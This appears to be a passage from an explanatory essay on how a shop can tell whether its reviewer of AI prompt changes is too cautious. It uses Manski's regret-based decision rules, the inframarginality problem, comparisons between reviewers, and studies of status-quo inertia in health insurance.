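We also can't use the record to separate harm from the cost of switching. If everyone agrees that *H* is 1, the reviewer's decisions still make sense if the cost of switching is 0.59 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.09 might be work the shop forgot to count, or the value the reviewer puts on leaving things as they are.

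Sometimes the strictness comes from a statistical rule, not a person. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, criticises the way medical researchers assume that a new treatment is no better than standard care and recommend it only if the data would be surprising on that assumption. Convention allows a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment but a 10–20% chance of wrongly keeping the old one. Manski objects that the theory behind the tests doesn't justify this imbalance or account for how much harm each error would do.

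Manski's main example is an early trial of a drug combination for severe COVID-19. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients who received the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 points more. Because the interval included zero, the researchers reported that they had observed no benefit, but this result can't show that the drugs didn't work. Manski accepts that favouring standard care might be reasonable when it is known to give good results, but in early 2020 there was no well-tried treatment for COVID-19.

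A company that adopts a prompt only when the gain is significant at the 5% level builds the same deference into its procedure, however open-minded its reviewers are. The rule also implies a ratio between the harm of a wrong approval and the benefit of a right one. Nobody at the company chose this ratio, and it changes with the size of the test set. Suppose half of the proposals bring the improvement the test was designed to find and the rest bring none. If the test set is only large enough to catch half of the real improvements, the 5% rule makes sense when a wrong approval does about 3.9 times as much harm as a right one does good. (The shop's reviewer has the same approval rates as this test.) With enough queries to catch 80%, the ratio falls to 2.7, and with enough to catch 95%, it falls to 1.

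Manski's preferred alternative is to judge rules by regret, the loss from choosing the worse option multiplied by the chance of choosing it. He recommends rules that keep the largest possible regret small. In common cases the simplest such rule, choosing whichever option did better in the trial, comes close to the best. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (2020) notes that this rule, unlike a hypothesis test, treats the old and new options symmetrically.

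In the shop's proposal, the new prompt leads by 15 answers. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. The shop would therefore keep the old prompt under a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, but adopt the new one under the simpler rule if the gain justifies switching. If the agent submitted the best of many attempts, though, the shop should apply the simpler rule only to results on fresh queries.

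Tests designed to limit regret may also be smaller. Manski reconsiders a trial of surgery for melanoma that enrolled 1,939 patients. Its designers were willing to accept a 17% chance of missing a difference of 5 percentage points in survival, a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Using a simple measure of patients' welfare, he and a colleague calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret within that limit.

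### Why average results mislead

Once the shop knows how some rejected changes would have turned out, it will be tempted to compare them with the approved ones. If the approved changes did much better, the reviewer seems to have drawn the line in the right place. But nearly any competent reviewer would pass this check. Here are the expected results for 100 better and 100 worse changes, for the shop's reviewer and for two others with the same ability and a different threshold:

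| | Changes approved | Improvements among approved | Improvements among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold if *H* = 4 | 32 | 95% | 41% |
| The shop's reviewer | 55 | 91% | 34% |
| Best threshold if *H* = 1 | 63 | 89% | 32% |

The gap between approved and rejected changes is almost the same in every row. It shows that these reviewers can recognise improvements, but not which reviewers are too strict.

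Averages can also mislead when the shop compares two kinds of approved change. The economist Gary Becker suggested a similar comparison to test for discrimination in lending. Researchers had been comparing approval rates, which can differ for reasons missing from their data, and Becker proposed comparing how approved borrowers fared instead. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants.

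Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, describe the inframarginality problem, which can make this test fail. Repayment rates may differ between groups even if the bank applies one standard to everyone, because one group may contain more applicants who far exceed it. The average includes these applicants, but only borderline cases show where the bank set its standard.

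Suppose the shop's reviewer approves any change that seems at least 75% likely to be better. Half of the small rewordings seem 80% likely to be better, and the other half 60%. Half of the complete redesigns seem 95% likely to be better, and the other half 30%. If these judgements are accurate, the approved redesigns will succeed 95% of the time and the approved rewordings 80%. The reviewer applies the same 75% standard to both, but the difference in success rates makes it look as if they demand more from a redesign, as somebody attached to the current prompt might. With other mixtures, a real double standard could produce equal success rates and go unnoticed.

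Simoiu and colleagues developed a method that estimates each group's standard and its mix of cases together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the simple comparison can give misleading results in practice. Their method depends on assumptions about how risk varies within each group, and few teams have close to that many decisions.

A smaller team can look for borderline cases directly. If the reviewer rates proposals from 1 to 6 and approves those rated 5 or 6, the team can test the ones rated 4. When *H* is 1, the reviewer should approve any change that is more than 75% likely to be an improvement. If 85% of the changes rated 4 turn out to be improvements, the reviewer is too strict, regardless of the averages.

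Disagreements between reviewers can also provide evidence of bias. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes earlier methods for selective labels that focus on cases where people disagree. Suppose the shop assigns 100 proposals at random to each of two reviewers. The stricter reviewer approves 40, and 36 turn out to be improvements. The more lenient one approves 60, and 50 are improvements. The 20 extra approvals therefore produced 14 extra improvements, a success rate of 70%. Those changes weren't worth adopting even at the 75% threshold, so the stricter reviewer did better. If there had been 17 extra improvements, the rate would have been 85%, and the stricter reviewer would have been too strict for changes that are easy to undo.

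Comparing a strict reviewer with a lenient one requires no test of rejected changes, because the lenient reviewer approved the borderline ones. The comparison assumes that the lenient reviewer would approve everything the strict one would, and that both judge equally well. A careless reviewer who approves at random would make a strict colleague's rejections look justified. And if all reviewers reject the same kind of change, as they might if they share an attachment to the current design, there are no disagreements to learn from.

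### Putting a price on staying put

Economists have estimated how much people give up by keeping what they have. *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) uses a major change to a large firm's staff health insurance. Handel's article for LSE, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), compares two groups of about 1,500 employees each, with almost identical demographics. Employees who joined in the year that premiums rose were much less likely to choose comprehensive cover than those who had joined a year earlier, many of whom already had it as their default.

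Handel then fitted a model of plan choice that allowed for each person's health risk and dislike of risk. He estimated that employees gave up an average of $2,032 a year because of inertia.

The newcomers serve as a comparison group, like the neutral group in a label-swap experiment, and a company with many AI systems could look for a similar comparison. Suppose teams launching a new assistant choose prompt B as soon as it leads A on the test, while teams already running A switch only when B leads by 20 answers. Inertia then accounts for a gap of 20 answers. If a lead of 12 answers would make up for two days of switching work over the time the company expects to use the prompt, the other 8 reflect status quo bias and anything else that nobody has counted.

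The subtraction is the weak point, because Handel's figure includes everything that made existing employees stay and that his model doesn't explain. That covers the time and trouble of changing plan as well as any irrational attachment. If existing employees had a good reason to stay that the model left out, the figure counts it as inertia. The figure also depends on the newcomers being a fair comparison and on the model describing people's health risks correctly. At the company, the teams already running A might know that it suits their customers, and the teams with a new assistant might have different customers.

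Some of the inertia may have causes other than a judgement about the options. USC's *Inattention and switching costs as sources of inertia in Medicare Part D* summarises research by Heiss, McFadden, Winter and colleagues on the US government's drug insurance for older people. As few as 10% of members shopped for a new plan and switched. The researchers separated two possible causes, which were not paying attention to the choice and expecting the switch to be costly.

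Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, give a reason to take inattention seriously. In the same programme, the government had assigned some members to default plans at random, so some got a bad match by chance. Members with a bad match were hardly any more likely to choose a plan for themselves, even when staying in the default meant taking substantially less medication. They estimate that two-thirds of the variation in who made an active choice came from temporary changes in a person's attention, rather than lasting differences between people.

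Estimates that use inaction to measure how strongly a reviewer prefers the status quo can therefore be wrong. If the shop's reviewer lets a prompt with a 20-answer lead expire unread, the estimate will count this as a preference for the old prompt worth at least 20 answers, even though the reviewer may never have known about the lead. The shop can reduce this error by logging whether the reviewer opened each proposal and excluding the unread ones. It can also check whether proposals with larger leads are more likely to get a decision. If they aren't, the delays probably reflect the reviewer's workload more than any opinion of the prompts.
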